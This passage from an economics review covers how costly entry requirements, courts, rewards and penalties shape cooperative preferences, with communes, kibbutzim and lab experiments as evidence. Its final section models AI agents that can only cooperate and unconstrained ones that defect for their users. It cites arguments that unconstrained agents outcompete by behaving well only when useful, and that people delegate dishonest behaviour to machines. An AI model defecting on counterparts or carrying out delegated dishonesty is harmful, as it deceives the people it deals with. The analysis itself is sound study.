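Whether the ban keeps free riders out depends on how much the members give. With an outside hour worth 0.6, the material payoffs are:

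| Hours each other member gives | Member who gives the same | Free rider who joins | Person who stays outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 9.6 | 10 |
| 10 | 16 | 18 | 10 |

In the first row free riders stay away, but members would also be materially better off leaving, so they belong only if they enjoy giving. In the second row everyone is better off in the group, free riders most of all. No number of hours in between keeps free riders out while leaving members materially better off. Holdahl and Wu's entry fee has the same problem, because any full fee that deters selfish players exceeds what cooperators gain materially from entering.

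Strictness also makes a group smaller. This doesn't matter in Holdahl and Wu's zone, because a member needs only one good partner. But a church with few members may be unable to run a school or look after its sick. Carvalho and Sacks (2021) add this advantage of size to the club model, so a religious leader has to choose between a large, inclusive club and a small, strict one. For example, if 100 lukewarm members give 2 hours each and 20 devoted members give 10 each, driving out the lukewarm members raises the average from about 3 hours to 10 but halves the total. In a working version, *The Economics of Religious Communities*, a rising share of highly committed members can split a community.

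### Did strict communes last longer?

A commune whose members share their work and its proceeds has a serious free-rider problem. If costly rules help solve it, communes with more such rules should last longer. Sosis and Bressler (2003), in *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, tested this with historical data on 83 nineteenth-century American communes, 30 of them religious and the rest secular. They recorded the constraints and rituals each commune imposed on its members.

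According to an *Economist* account of Sosis's research, quoted on the blog Overcoming Bias, a secular commune was up to four times as likely as a religious one to break up in any one year. For example, if 5 per cent of religious communes and 20 per cent of secular ones closed each year, about half the religious communes would still exist after 13 years, but only three years would pass before about half the secular ones had closed. Religious communes with more constraints lasted longer, but constraints made no such difference among secular communes.

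This last result is hard to explain by screening alone. The biologist David Sloan Wilson points out in *My Spiritual Journey Part 5* that religion plays no part in the theory of costly commitment. If religious communes last longer only because they demand more, demanding secular communes should last longer too. The *Economist*'s account concludes that constraints work only when combined with religious belief. Perhaps believers mind the sacrifice less, or stay for reasons unrelated to who else has joined.

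The rules may not have caused the communes to last longer. A commune that survives for fifty years has more time to adopt rules, and to leave records of them, than one that closes after two. The contrast with secular communes is weak evidence against this explanation, since they should also have added rules as they aged, but few of them may have lasted long enough to do so. Fervent founders may also have been more willing both to accept harsh rules and to keep going. Finally, historians are most likely to miss communes that failed within months. If many of those were strict, the surviving records overstate how long strict communes lasted.

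Data on modern communes give another reason for caution. Bader, Mencken and Parker (2006), in *Where Have All the Communes Gone?*, studied 454 communes and argue that earlier work typically compared religion and survival without controlling for other factors. When they added controls, religion had no significant direct effect on survival, but a commune's population, age and ownership of its land did. The study doesn't test strictness itself, but it shows how easily a comparison of religious and secular groups can pick up the effects of other differences between them.

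### Who joins a kibbutz, and who leaves?

Israeli kibbutzim traditionally shared income equally, which attracts people who intend to shirk and people who cannot earn much elsewhere. *Testing Self-Selection in Migration* tracked people entering and leaving kibbutzim and found that entrants had earned less beforehand than comparable people who did not enter, especially among the more educated. Those who left were better educated than those who stayed. An entry rule therefore has to deal with hidden ability as well as hidden selfishness, and willingness to join is not good evidence that someone is able or unselfish.

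According to Stanford Magazine, kibbutzim put prospective members through long trial periods. They did not rely on costly entry requirements. A trial shows what an applicant can do, but a selfish applicant who thinks ahead can work hard until it ends, like the selfish players who cooperate until the last round of a repeated dilemma.

Leaving was expensive as well. Members owned no private property, so, as the economist Ran Abramitzky told the magazine, "you can take your brain with you, but you can't take your house". *The Limits of Equality* (Abramitzky, 2008) examines a financial crisis of the late 1980s that hit some kibbutzim harder than others. Greater wealth made members less likely to leave and helped kibbutzim keep incomes equal. Because the crisis changed what members stood to lose, this is better evidence of cause and effect than a comparison of communes with many and few rules.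 But it is evidence about the cost of leaving, which keeps able people in whether or not they like cooperating.

### Paying to join in the laboratory

Another weakness of field studies is that people may join a demanding group because they like its demands, not because they hope to find reliable partners there. Aimone, Iannaccone and colleagues (2013), in *Endogenous Group Formation Via Unproductive Costs*, therefore removed religion and group identity. They used the public goods game of Fischbacher and colleagues, with ten tokens per player. Each token put into the common project paid 0.4 experimental dollars to each of the four members.

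In the ordinary version, a player earned 1 for each token she kept. In the sacrifice version, each player chose a lower return, between 0.55 and 0.95. The experimenters ranked players by their choices and grouped them in fours from the highest down, and each group's return was the average of its members' choices. By choosing less than 0.95, a player could give up income to be grouped with others who would do the same. A purely selfish player would still keep every token at any of these returns.

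The main experiment had 120 students at George Mason University. The experimenters assigned another 40 to groups at random, so that these students faced the lower returns without having chosen them. The table gives average contributions, in tokens out of ten:

| Return on a token kept | Chosen groups, first sacrifice round | Random groups, first sacrifice round | Chosen groups, second sacrifice round | Random groups, second sacrifice round |
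|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55–0.65 | 7.0 | 4.1 | 7.3 | 4.4 |
| 0.70–0.90 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| 0.95 | 1.9 | 4.5 | 1.4 | 1.8 |

In the first round, randomly assigned players gave about as much when the sacrifice was large as when it was minimal. The gap between the groups players chose, 7.0 compared with 1.9, therefore came mainly from who joined them. In the second round, random groups also gave more where the return was low, which suggests some substitution. But each figure for the random groups comes from only 12 or 16 people.

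Sixty of the students had played the ordinary game first, which shows how they behaved before any sacrifice was possible. None of the 12 free riders among them later chose a sacrifice, while 14 of the 25 conditional cooperators did.

The sorting was still incomplete. When Aimone and colleagues classified all 120 students by their conduct in the sacrifice rounds, about one free rider in six had chosen a sacrifice. Their model predicts such "infiltrators", for the reason in the earlier table: the more the members of a group give, the more a free rider gains by joining. If the most demanding groups had a return of 0.6, the first-round averages imply these earnings:

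| Player | Earnings |
|---|---|
| Average member of a most demanding group | 13.0 |
| Free rider in a most demanding group | 14.4 |
| Free rider in a group with a return of 0.95 | 11.8 |

Here the members of demanding groups do better than free riders outside, which is necessary for cooperative preferences to spread. But they do so only because the free riders stayed out. A free rider who had entered would have earned more than anybody, just as a member's selfish child does in Holdahl and Wu's zone. Entering was still risky, because a player could not know which group his choice would put him in or how generous it would be. Aimone and colleagues estimate that infiltration would have been profitable only about half the time. These earnings are also only a rough guide, because the most demanding groups in that round contained just 12 people.

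Sorting takes good partners away from everyone else. In the first round, people in the groups with a return of 0.95 gave less than half as much when they had chosen their group as when the experimenters had assigned them at random. Casoria and Ciccone, in *Do upfront investments increase cooperation?*, found something similar in a prisoner's dilemma in which players first made an investment that raised the payoff from cooperation. When the investment was small, players cooperated less if they had chosen it than if the experimenters had imposed it. Casoria and Ciccone suggest that people took a small voluntary investment as a sign of unwillingness to cooperate.

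### How large should the sacrifice be?

Lang, Chvaja and colleagues (2022), in *Advertising cooperative phenotype through costly signals facilitates collective action*, compared a large sacrifice with a small one. A journal approved their plan before they collected data. They used the method of Fischbacher and colleagues to sort 372 Czech students into cooperators, selfish players and "tempted" players, who cooperate only when free riding would bring them little. The students then chose between two groups for a five-round public goods game, with 40 crowns each to divide in every round. Joining one group cost nothing. In the other, every member lost part of the 40 crowns before each round, and nobody received the money.

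| | Loss of 6 crowns a round | Loss of 1 crown a round |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperators who chose the costly group | 57% | 67% |
| Tempted players who chose it | 46% | 70% |
| Selfish players who chose it | 32% | 61% |
| Average earnings in the costly group | about 286 crowns | about 313 crowns |
| Average earnings in the free group | about 287 crowns | about 284 crowns |

The large loss kept out most selfish players, but also 43 per cent of the cooperators. In the models, all conditional cooperators have the same b, so a single fee can admit all of them. Real people differ, so a fee high enough to deter most selfish people will also deter cooperators who care less about cooperation or expect less from the others.

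Players in the group with the large loss contributed more of what they had left, and they rarely contributed nothing. But each had thrown away 30 crowns over the five rounds, which used up the benefit of better partners. The small loss hardly separated the types, yet the people who accepted it earned the most. Lang and colleagues had predicted the opposite. They suggest that a single large sacrifice at the start, like an initiation, might work better than one in every round. A single sacrifice would also be closer to an entry fee.

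An entry requirement can sort people without wasting the money they give up. In *Playing with the good guys* (Brekke, Hauge and colleagues, 2011), people chose between "blue" groups, where each member received a fixed extra payment, and "red" groups, where the experimenters gave the same sum per member to the Red Cross instead. A substantial share chose red. Contributions in the red groups started higher and stayed high, while those in the blue groups showed the usual decline. Someone who cares about the Red Cross gives up less by choosing red than a selfish person does, so a gift to charity can separate people who would dislike a plain fee equally. However, it identifies generous people, who are not always the people who return cooperation.

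### Does the sorting last?

Bohnet and Kübler (2005), in *Compensating the cooperators*, tested sorting in the prisoner's dilemma itself. The payoffs were T = $5, R = $3.50, P = $1.50 and S = 0. An "insured" version raised S, the payoff to a cooperator whose partner defected, to $1. A selfish player would still do best by defecting, so he gained nothing from the insurance and would prefer the insured version only if it attracted cooperators.

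The experimenters assigned one of the two versions to each of 48 students in the Boston area. Another 204 took part in auctions, in which the highest bidders won the right to play the insured version and all paid the same price. Everyone played five periods, each with a new partner. The table gives the share who cooperated, with the eight auction sessions taken together:

| | Insured, period 1 | Standard, period 1 | Insured, period 5 | Standard, period 5 |
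|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned | 29% | 42% | 8% | 8% |
| Auction | about 51% | about 21% | about 17% | about 3% |

The insurance alone did not make people cooperate more, but the auction drew cooperators into the insured game. Even there, half the players defected in the first period. Only 24 per cent of cooperators who met a defector then ever cooperated again, compared with 75 per cent of those whose first partner had cooperated. By the fifth period, so little cooperation was left that the auction could do little to separate cooperators from defectors. Cooperation declined just as steeply in the two sessions that held only one auction, so the defectors present from the start were enough to cause the decline, and those who bought their way in later cannot have been its main cause.

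Buyers also paid a high price. In one session, a cooperator paid $2.25 to enter the insured game and could expect to earn about $2.11 from playing it in the first period, while a defector in the standard game paid nothing and could expect about $2.24. In five of the six sessions that held an auction every period, first-period prices and cooperation rates imply that cooperative buyers could expect less, after the entry price, than defectors in the standard game. The theory predicts this for people who pay the full entry fee. If preferences had spread according to payoffs, the auction would have put cooperators at a disadvantage even though it sorted people.

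Bohnet and Kübler compare their result with a public goods experiment by Ehrhart and Keser, in which people could leave their groups and start new ones. Cooperators there were "on the run from less cooperative ones who follow them around". Sorting worked better in an experiment by Page and colleagues, where people chose new partners after seeing each other's past contributions. Cooperators in that experiment didn't depend on a price to sort people, because these contributions partly revealed their partners' types.

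An entry requirement can also be a commitment of time. In *Long-term commitment and cooperation*, Schneider and Weber let players in a finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma choose how long to stay with a partner. Many avoided long commitments, and uncooperative players were less likely to make them than conditional cooperators. Players cooperated more in long relationships they had chosen than in equally long ones the experimenters had imposed, and in one condition they cooperated 98 per cent of the time.

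Long commitments suit cooperators better than cheats. A cheat does best by moving from one victim to the next, but a long commitment keeps him with one partner, who will stop cooperating once he has cheated her. A cooperator who finds a good partner loses nothing by committing, so long commitments avoid the main problem of a fee. But a patient selfish player can also commit himself, behave well and cheat at the end, so cooperation in 98 per cent of rounds doesn't prove that 98 per cent of the players liked cooperating.

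### Why don't more free riders join?

The most recent experiments come from LEVYNA, a research group at Masaryk University that includes Lang. *The role of costly commitment signals in assorting cooperators during intergroup conflict* reports four studies with 1,440 Americans, in which groups competed for resources. Costly signals again brought together more cooperative people, whose groups would have won most of the contests. The signals had no such effect when the experimenters told people to send them. As in the first round of Aimone and colleagues' experiment, the sacrifice selected people who were already cooperative rather than making people more cooperative.

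Free riders may stay out because they correctly judge that they would lose by joining, or because they misjudge what they would gain. Bohnet and Kübler describe an experiment by Orbell and Dawes in which people could decline to play a prisoner's dilemma. Those who chose to play cooperated more than people who had to play, and Orbell and Dawes argued that selfish people had opted out because they underestimated how many others would cooperate.

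*Differential cost-benefit estimation stabilizes cooperative benefits of commitment signals* (Lang, 2025) reports three further studies, with 1,341 participants, on the idea that biased estimates of a signal's costs and benefits keep outsiders from faking it. *Estimated costs and benefits of participation in an extreme ritual in Mauritius* traces this idea to Sosis, who suggested more than twenty years ago that devoted members see rituals as less costly than outsiders do. In the 2022 experiment, 30 per cent of selfish players called the large sacrifice wasteful or too expensive, compared with 14 per cent of cooperators.

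Which explanation is right matters a great deal for evolution. If free riders stay out because joining really would leave them worse off, the sorting can last as long as the entry requirement does. If they stay out by mistake, a selfish person who judges the group correctly can join and earn more than its members, and selection will favour him. Sorting that depends on such mistakes is likely to fade as people learn.

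Cooperators may also become more careful with experience. LEVYNA describes another recent experiment in which cooperators with more time to think were more likely to choose cheap signals, and those signals predicted cooperation more reliably. If this holds elsewhere, a modest price may sort people well enough while letting cooperators keep more of their gains from cooperating.

### What happens to the members' children?

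All these experiments sort people whose preferences are already fixed, so they do not test whether members' children inherit a liking for cooperation or whether the type that earns more spreads. The nearest evidence on inheritance, from the kibbutz, is discouraging. According to a study quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Capitalist Kibbutz* (2022), the founders' strong idealism had helped to limit shirking, but the second and third generations were less idealistic. By the 1990s members were complaining about shirkers.

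This could have happened even if the founders' children were not selfish. People who leave home to found a commune are far more idealistic than average. Suppose they score 10 points above the national average on a scale of idealism, and each generation is half as far above that average as its parents. The second generation will then score 5 points above average and the third 2.5, even if shirkers have no advantage. A costly entry requirement selects unusual people, and the more unusual they are, the further their children are likely to fall back toward the average.

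A decline in idealism does not directly measure b, and kibbutzim differ from the zone in many other ways. But the zone depends most on the assumption that children always share their parents' type, and in the kibbutzim that assumption seems to have failed within two generations.

Experimenters could study this more directly. In *Cultural evolution in the laboratory*, Baum and Richerson (2025) had successive "generations" of ten students play a public goods game. Each generation passed on written advice or a few experienced members to the next, and over time the groups learned to coordinate their punishment of defectors. A similar experiment could charge the first generation for entry, give their successors a discount, and let higher earners pass their advice on to more people. If some successors to cooperative members were selfish, the experiment would also show how quickly the selfish players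 took over the group.

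## How do laws, penalties and rewards change which preferences survive?

An entry fee helps cooperators by changing whom they meet, but most laws change the payoff from an action. A court may fine traders who keep goods without sending any back, or a government may pay a bonus to those who deal fairly. Such rules treat everyone who takes the same action alike, which limits how much they can help cooperative preferences when types are hidden.

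If first movers in the parcel game send goods to everyone and cheats pay a fine f, a selfish second mover gets 5 − f and a conditional cooperator gets 3. Each moves second half the time, so selfish players lead by (2 − f)/2 on average. A fine of 1 cuts this lead from 1 to 0.5. A fine above 2 makes selfish players deal fairly too, so both types get 3. Cooperators never get ahead, however large the fine, as the imitation argument implies. A bonus for returning goods has the same effect on the lead, but somebody has to pay it every time someone returns goods, whereas a fine that deters all cheating costs only the upkeep of the court.

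### Why a mediocre court can be bad for honesty

Laws affect preferences more when people can tell something about their partners. Bohnet, Frey and Huck (2001) found in *More Order with Less Law* that, in that case, honest preferences can spread under weak enforcement and die out under medium enforcement.

Their reasoning also works in the parcel game. Suppose a court catches a cheat with probability e and makes him pay his victim 3. The victim then ends up with 3 and the cheat with 2. On average, a cheat gets 5 − 3e and his victim gets 3e.

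A first mover gains by sending goods even to a known cheat if 3e > 1, so he stops caring about his partner's character once e exceeds (P − S)/(R − S) = 1/3. A selfish second mover deals fairly only if 5 − 3e < 3, which means e must exceed (T − R)/(R − S) = 2/3. When e is between 1/3 and 2/3, first movers trust everyone and cheats still profit.

| Chance of conviction | If types are visible | If types are hidden |
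|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Cooperators lead by 1 and take over | Cooperators lose share until trade stops |
| From 1/3 to 2/3 | Selfish players lead by (2 − 3e)/2 and take over | The same |
| Above 2/3 | Everyone deals fairly and the types tie | The same |

Bohnet and colleagues assume that first movers recognise their partners' types. An imperfect sign of type is enough if it is informative, but they show that without any sign, weak enforcement drives out honesty too.

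A weak court can leave fewer hidden cooperators than no court at all. With e = 0.2, even a selfish first mover sends goods when at least one sixth of the population would return them, compared with one third without a court. For a conditional cooperator with b = 3, the threshold is about 7 per cent, compared with 17 per cent. The court makes cheating less profitable, so cooperators decline more slowly, but first movers keep sending goods when cooperators are rarer, so the decline goes further. A population that starts with 60 per cent cooperators settles at less than 8 per cent after about 15 generations, compared with 15 per cent after six generations without a court.

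Bohnet and colleagues' conclusion that medium enforcement is the worst regime also depends on types being visible. When they are, a weak court eventually leaves a population of cooperators who get 3 each, while a medium court leaves selfish players who average 2.5. When types are hidden, the medium court still leads to an average of 2.5, but under the weak court trade stops and everyone gets 1. A medium court then makes people better off than a weak one, even though it eliminates the cooperators.

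### What happened in the laboratory

Bohnet and colleagues tested their theory with 154 students at Berkeley and Harvard. The first mover could either settle for 50 cents for each player or offer the second mover a contract. If the second mover honoured it, both got $1.50. If the second mover broke it and the court convicted him, he got $1.20 and the first mover still got $1.50. If he broke it and was not convicted, he got $2.50 and the first mover got 20 cents.

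With these payoffs, offering a contract to a known cheat is worthwhile once the chance of conviction passes 23 per cent, but a selfish second mover honours it only above 77 per cent. The experimenters used chances of 10, 50 and 90 per cent for the first three rounds. In five of the six sessions, with 138 students, partners changed every round. The pooled results for those sessions fit the theory:

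| Chance of conviction, rounds 1–3 | First movers who offered a contract | Contracts that second movers honoured |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 51% | 51% |
| 50% | 93% | 32% |
| 90% | 100% | 86% |

The second movers' figure in the first row combines results that differed widely between the universities. Second movers honoured one contract out of eight at Berkeley and 20 out of 33 at Harvard.

From round four to round nine, the chance of conviction was 10 per cent for everyone. Second movers honoured 41 per cent of contracts in round four and 77 per cent in round nine. Of the 69 second movers, 33 switched from breaking contracts to honouring them, and none switched back. Bohnet and colleagues conclude that weak enforcement had made people more trustworthy.

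The experiment doesn't show that weak enforcement caused the rise in honesty, because no session kept the chance of enforcement at 50 or 90 per cent for all nine rounds as a comparison. The model's mechanism also could not have worked in the laboratory. Honest types spread in the model because they win more contracts, but the students learned only how many contracts their whole group had offered and honoured, so an honest second mover was no more likely to receive an offer than a cheat.

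Honesty was highest in the last round, when second movers no longer had a reason to keep first movers willing to trust the group, though that motive may have contributed to their good behaviour earlier. By contrast, in the one session with fixed partners, every pair made and honoured a contract in round eight, but no first mover offered one in round nine.

After the experimenters removed strong enforcement, second movers who had started under it honoured few contracts at first. In round four they honoured two out of nine, while those who had been under weak enforcement from the start honoured eight out of 13. By round nine the difference had almost gone, at eight out of ten and ten out of 12, although these samples are very small.

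### Courts that cannot see who cheated

Courts often have to guess whether anyone cheated. *Trust, Treason, and Trials* (Huck 1998) models a joint project in which only one partner sees the result and can pretend that it failed. Huck uses the model to argue that laws affect preferences in the long run, and that legislators should not ignore this. As Bohnet and colleagues describe his result, good behaviour requires smaller punishments if preferences can change than if they are fixed.

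In Huck's model, the law stays the same while preferences evolve. In *Evolutionary Norm Enforcement*, Güth and Ockenfels (2000) let verdicts change as well. An investor gives money to an entrepreneur, whose project fails through bad luck with probability w. If it succeeds, the entrepreneur can repay the investor, so that each gets 1, or keep everything and get r, which is between 1 and 2. After a loss, the court knows only how common bad luck is and how trustworthy entrepreneurs generally are. It orders compensation if cheating is a more likely explanation than bad luck.

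Suppose that bad luck ruins one project in ten. If 70 per cent of entrepreneurs are trustworthy, 27 per cent of contracts end in cheating and 10 per cent in bad luck, so the court convicts. If 95 per cent are trustworthy, cheating accounts for only 4.5 per cent, and the court dismisses the case. When it convicts, honesty is the better policy, provided that compensation is at least r − 1. When it dismisses cases, cheating is. The trustworthy share therefore settles where the two explanations are equally likely, at

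(1 − 2w)/(1 − w),

or 89 per cent. If one project in five fails through bad luck, it settles at 75 per cent.

A court that requires stronger proof in order to protect the innocent leaves more cheats among entrepreneurs. With w = 10 per cent, 67 per cent of entrepreneurs stay trustworthy if the court convicts only when it is more than 75 per cent sure of cheating. If the court has to be more than 90 per cent sure, it never convicts, and trustworthiness disappears. If the court convicted after every loss, all entrepreneurs would repay when they could, but an honest one would also pay compensation for bad luck one time in ten.

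The trustworthy share includes people who repay only because they fear the court, so it doesn't measure how many have a conscience. The imitation argument still applies to conscience itself. While the court convicts, selfish entrepreneurs repay and earn as much as conscientious ones. While it dismisses cases, they earn r instead of 1. Such a court can at most stop the share of conscientious entrepreneurs from falling.

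Güth and Ockenfels warn that if incentives alone keep people honest, inner trustworthiness may fade, and cooperation may then fail in dealings that courts cannot reach. A later article, *The coevolution of morality and legal institutions* (2005), finds that morality spreads when people can detect one another's preferences.

### When preferences also shape the law

People who distrust each other may demand stricter laws, which in turn affect what the next generation is like. Bisin and Verdier (2023), in *Advances in the Economic Theory of Cultural Transmission*, survey models of this feedback. They call culture and institutions complements if each strengthens the other, and substitutes if each weakens the other.

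Their own model of upbringing shows how a law can do either, even without changing what anyone earns. The more parents would dislike having a child with different values, the more effort they put into passing on their own. If this dislike is D for cooperative parents and d for selfish parents, the share of cooperators in the simplest version settles at D/(D + d).

If D is 2 and d is 1, two thirds of people are cooperators. If a strict court makes selfish children behave well anyway, cooperative parents may worry less about having a selfish child, because the court replaces part of the upbringing. If D then falls to 0.5, the share of cooperators falls to one third. But if the law mainly opens up trade in which cooperators thrive, cooperative parents may care more about raising cooperators. If D rises to 4, the share rises to 80 per cent.

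Bisin and Verdier mention examples of both kinds. In a 2008 model, Guido Tabellini found that legal systems that rely on local enforcement tend to undermine the transmission of cooperative values. In work by Philippe Aghion and others, people in low-trust economies demand more regulation of new firms to protect themselves from dishonest entrepreneurs. In other models, norms of honesty and institutions that encourage trade support each other.

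When culture and institutions support each other, small initial differences can have lasting effects. Avner Greif and Tabellini compare clans, which rely on loyalty among relatives, with corporations such as guilds and cities, which bring strangers together under impersonal rules. People whose morality is limited to their own group favour clans, and those with a more general morality favour corporations. Each organisation helps spread the values that sustain it, so two societies that differ only in their initial mix of values can grow apart. Greif and Tabellini use this process to explain how China and Europe developed over the last thousand years.

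An institution can also become unnecessary because it has worked. In a model by Migliaccio and Verdier, local communities choose how much to separate cooperators from others, and separation is costly. Communities first increase separation as cooperation spreads from neighbouring places, then stop separating once cooperators are common enough locally.

Political power can protect a preference from material selection altogether. Wu models two groups with different preferences that compete for high positions in society, first in *Political Institutions and Preference Evolution* (2016) and later in *Political institutions and the evolution of character traits* (2017). Under exclusive institutions, any preference can prevail, so a society can get stuck with one that leads to poor economic results. Under inclusive institutions, only the preference that gives its holders the largest comparative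 advantage in high positions can prevail. Inclusive institutions make selection stronger, but this helps cooperators only if they have that advantage.

### Should an institution reward cooperators or those who punish cheats?

Much of the research on rewards and penalties models competition among fixed strategies and leaves out preferences. Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions*, study a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with defectors and three kinds of cooperator. Plain cooperators only cooperate, punishers also give up some of their own payoff to reduce a defector's, and rewarders give up some of theirs to increase a cooperator's. An institution can raise or lower the payoff of any of the four strategies.

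They find that subsidies for plain cooperators have little effect, whereas subsidies for punishers and rewarders substantially raise cooperation and total welfare. An example with the standard payoffs suggests why. Suppose that 20 people in 100 defect, nobody rewards, and a punisher gives up 1 to take 3 from each defector she meets. Defectors then do worse than plain cooperators only if more than 60 people in 100 are punishers. But punishers earn 0.2 less than plain cooperators, who benefit from the punishment without punishing anyone themselves. Plain cooperators therefore gradually replace punishers until defecting is profitable again. A subsidy of 0.2 for punishers would prevent this, while a subsidy for plain cooperators would speed it up.

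Nguyen and colleagues found that only penalties on defectors worked consistently among those an institution could impose. Punishing the punishers, as a state might do to stop vigilantes, reduced cooperation. They also count the institution's spending as a loss, following a 2025 argument by Han and others that the policy with the most cooperation isn't always best for society. Punishment by peers increased cooperation the most, but rewards were better for welfare because punishment lowers the payoffs of both the punisher and the punished, and nobody receives what they lose.

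According to Dartmouth's *For Cooperation That Lasts, Reward Beats Punishment* (2026), Feng Fu and Alina Glaubitz found that rewarding people who consistently cooperate does more to sustain cooperation than punishing those who don't.

Small penalties can be enough if people are free to stay out of the game. Suppose an authority in the simultaneous dilemma can impose total fines of 0.5 times the number of players, split among the defectors. If everyone defects, each pays 0.5 and keeps 0.5, which is more than the 0 that a lone cooperator would get. If nearly everyone cooperates, the few defectors split the same total, so each pays a huge fine. Both states are stable, so a population of defectors will keep defecting.

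Suppose that playing costs 0.75 and that people who stay away get 0. Defectors lose 0.25 each by playing, so they leave. If two cooperators come back and meet, they gain 2.25 each, so others have a reason to copy them. Once more than about 71 per cent of the players cooperate, the fines keep defectors' payoffs below cooperators'. This entry fee lets cooperation start again by making mutual defection worse than staying away, whereas Holdahl and Wu's separates cooperators from selfish players.

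None of these strategy models tracks preferences, so when cooperation rises after a subsidy, they can't be used to tell whether people have come to like cooperating or do it for the money. The two groups would behave differently if the subsidy ended. Ao and Wu cite a 2026 working paper by Wu and Xiong, *Self-Liquidating Incentives and the Evolution of Cooperation: Rewarding Selfishness to Eliminate It*.

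### Can incentives drive out good motives?

In the evolutionary models, a law changes preferences slowly, by changing which type earns more. Many psychologists and economists think incentives can also weaken a person's good motives directly. For example, a fine may make cheating feel like something one can pay for.

In the parcel game, this would mean that a fine, f, lowers b. A conditional cooperator returns goods if b + f is at least T − R = 2, so she returns them when b = 3 and there is no fine. If a fine of 1 reduced her b to 0.5, b + f would be only 1.5 and she would cheat. A fine of 2 or more would make her return goods whatever happened to b, so a small fine could be worse than a large one or none.

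Bohnet and colleagues cite studies that found such effects on people's willingness to pay taxes, their sense of civic duty and parents' discipline at a daycare centre. They also mention that Toshio Yamagishi and others have suggested that Japanese participants in experiments are less trusting and trustworthy than Americans because Japan relies more on formal assurance. A comparison of two countries is weak evidence for this, since the countries differ in many other ways.

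There is also evidence that law and trust support each other. In *The Complementarity Between Trust and Contract Enforcement*, Bartling, Fehr and colleagues (2025) find that trust, which they define as a belief that others are trustworthy, makes enforcement more useful rather than replacing it.

Both effects can occur in the parcel game. Suppose a selfish first mover comes to believe that 25 per cent of people return goods, when he used to think it was 10 per cent. The table gives his expected payoff from sending goods, which has to reach 1:

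| Chance of conviction | If he expects 10% to return goods | If he expects 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| 20% | 0.84 | 1.20 |
| 50% | 1.65 | 1.88 |

Without a court, his greater trust doesn't change whether he sends the goods. With a weak court, it is enough to make him send them, so enforcement and trust work together. With a medium court, he sends them with or without the greater trust, so trust is no longer necessary.

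Laws can also support cooperation by making relationships last. *Trust and the Law* (2022) notes that laws protect property, enforce contracts and make stable long-term trading relationships possible. In the repeated dilemma, such a law raises the continuation probability δ, which may be enough to make selfish traders deal honestly too.

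## What happens when people play through AI agents?

A court punishes people after they cheat, but people might use AI agents to show in advance that they will not cheat. Ao and Wu imagine a future in which AI agents deal with each other on people's behalf, and some agents cannot defect. They find that such agents can produce cooperation that people with hidden preferences could not manage alone, but that cooperative preferences become rarer as a result.

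### An AI that can only cooperate

People meet at random to play the simultaneous dilemma once, and each chooses one of two AI agents, both free of charge. The "moral" AI can only cooperate, while the unconstrained AI does whatever its user wants. Before acting, players see which AI their partner has chosen but not what their partner prefers.

Suppose that b = 3 and that 40 per cent of people are conditional cooperators. Without AI, they would cooperate only if they made up at least half of the population, so everyone defects and gets 1. A conditional cooperator who adopts the moral AI can do better, because other conditional cooperators see that she will send goods and prefer to send some too. She gets a utility of 6 from each of them and 0 from each selfish player. If she is the first to adopt it, she gains on average when 6x is above 1, or in general when

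x > (P − S) / (R + b − S) = 1/6.

A player who shows that her AI has to cooperate in effect moves first, so she has the same threshold as first movers in the sequential dilemma.

Some conditional cooperators still keep the unconstrained AI. They cooperate with anyone who has the moral one, so switching would change their results only with partners who also have an unconstrained AI. If such a partner is a conditional cooperator, the moral AI turns mutual defection into mutual cooperation and raises the user's utility from 1 to 6. If he is selfish, it lowers her utility from 1 to 0. As more conditional cooperators adopt the moral AI, the remaining users of the unconstrained one are increasingly selfish. Gains and losses balance when the share of conditional cooperators who have adopted it is

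1 − (1 − x)(P − S) / [x(R + b − P)],

which is 70 per cent at x = 40 per cent. Selfish players never adopt it. They could earn trust with it, but only by giving up the chance to cheat. Robson and Samuelson's objection to facial signals, that selfish people can learn to fake them, therefore doesn't apply here.

| | Share of population | Average material payoff | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
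| Conditional cooperator, moral AI | 28% | 1.20 | 2.40 |
| Conditional cooperator, unconstrained AI | 12% | 1.56 | 2.40 |
| Selfish player, unconstrained AI | 60% | 2.12 | 2.12 |

All three groups gain more than the 1 they would get without AI.

### More cooperation, then fewer cooperators

Conditional cooperators now average 1.31, which is 0.81 less than selfish players, who cheat every user of the moral AI they meet. Types are still hidden, matching is still random and both AIs are free to everyone, so the imitation argument applies in full. Under Holdahl and Wu's growth rule, the population changes as follows:

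| Generation | Conditional cooperators | Share of them with moral AI | Their material payoff | Selfish player's material payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 70% | 1.31 | 2.12 |
| 1 | 29% | 51% | 1.08 | 1.60 |
| 2 | 22% | 28% | 0.99 | 1.24 |
| 3 | 18% | 10% | 0.99 | 1.07 |
| 4 | 17% | 2% | 1.00 | 1.01 |

The share of conditional cooperators approaches one sixth, and adoption approaches zero. Without the moral AI, everyone would have defected and earned the same, so the share would have stayed at 40 per cent. The population cooperates partially for a few generations, then returns to universal defection with fewer than half as many conditional cooperators as it started with.

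When more than half of the population are conditional cooperators, they may cooperate even through unconstrained AIs, and which AI they use then makes no difference to them. Selfish players do better in every equilibrium in this range too. The share of conditional cooperators in any mixed population therefore falls to one sixth if it starts above that.

Ao and Wu compare this with Dan Hendrycks's 2023 argument that AI systems without moral constraints may have a competitive advantage because they can behave well when it is useful and still take other profitable actions. The moral AI also disappears in Ao and Wu's model, but it does so because the people who want it for its constraint become fewer and fewer.

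The model assumes that b stays the same when people delegate to an AI. Ao and Wu cite experiments by Nils Köbis and others in which people asked machines for more dishonest behaviour when they could set a general goal instead of specifying each action. If delegation also weakened people's liking for mutual cooperation, the threshold for adoption would rise. At b = 2.5, for example, it would be about 18 per cent, and selection would stop slightly earlier.

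### Unseen commitments and constraints that fail

Companies do not yet sell AI agents with a reliable label certifying that they cannot defect. Ao and Wu mention the Agent2Agent protocol, an emerging standard under which an agent publishes a card with details such as its provider and version. The card does not certify what the agent cannot do.

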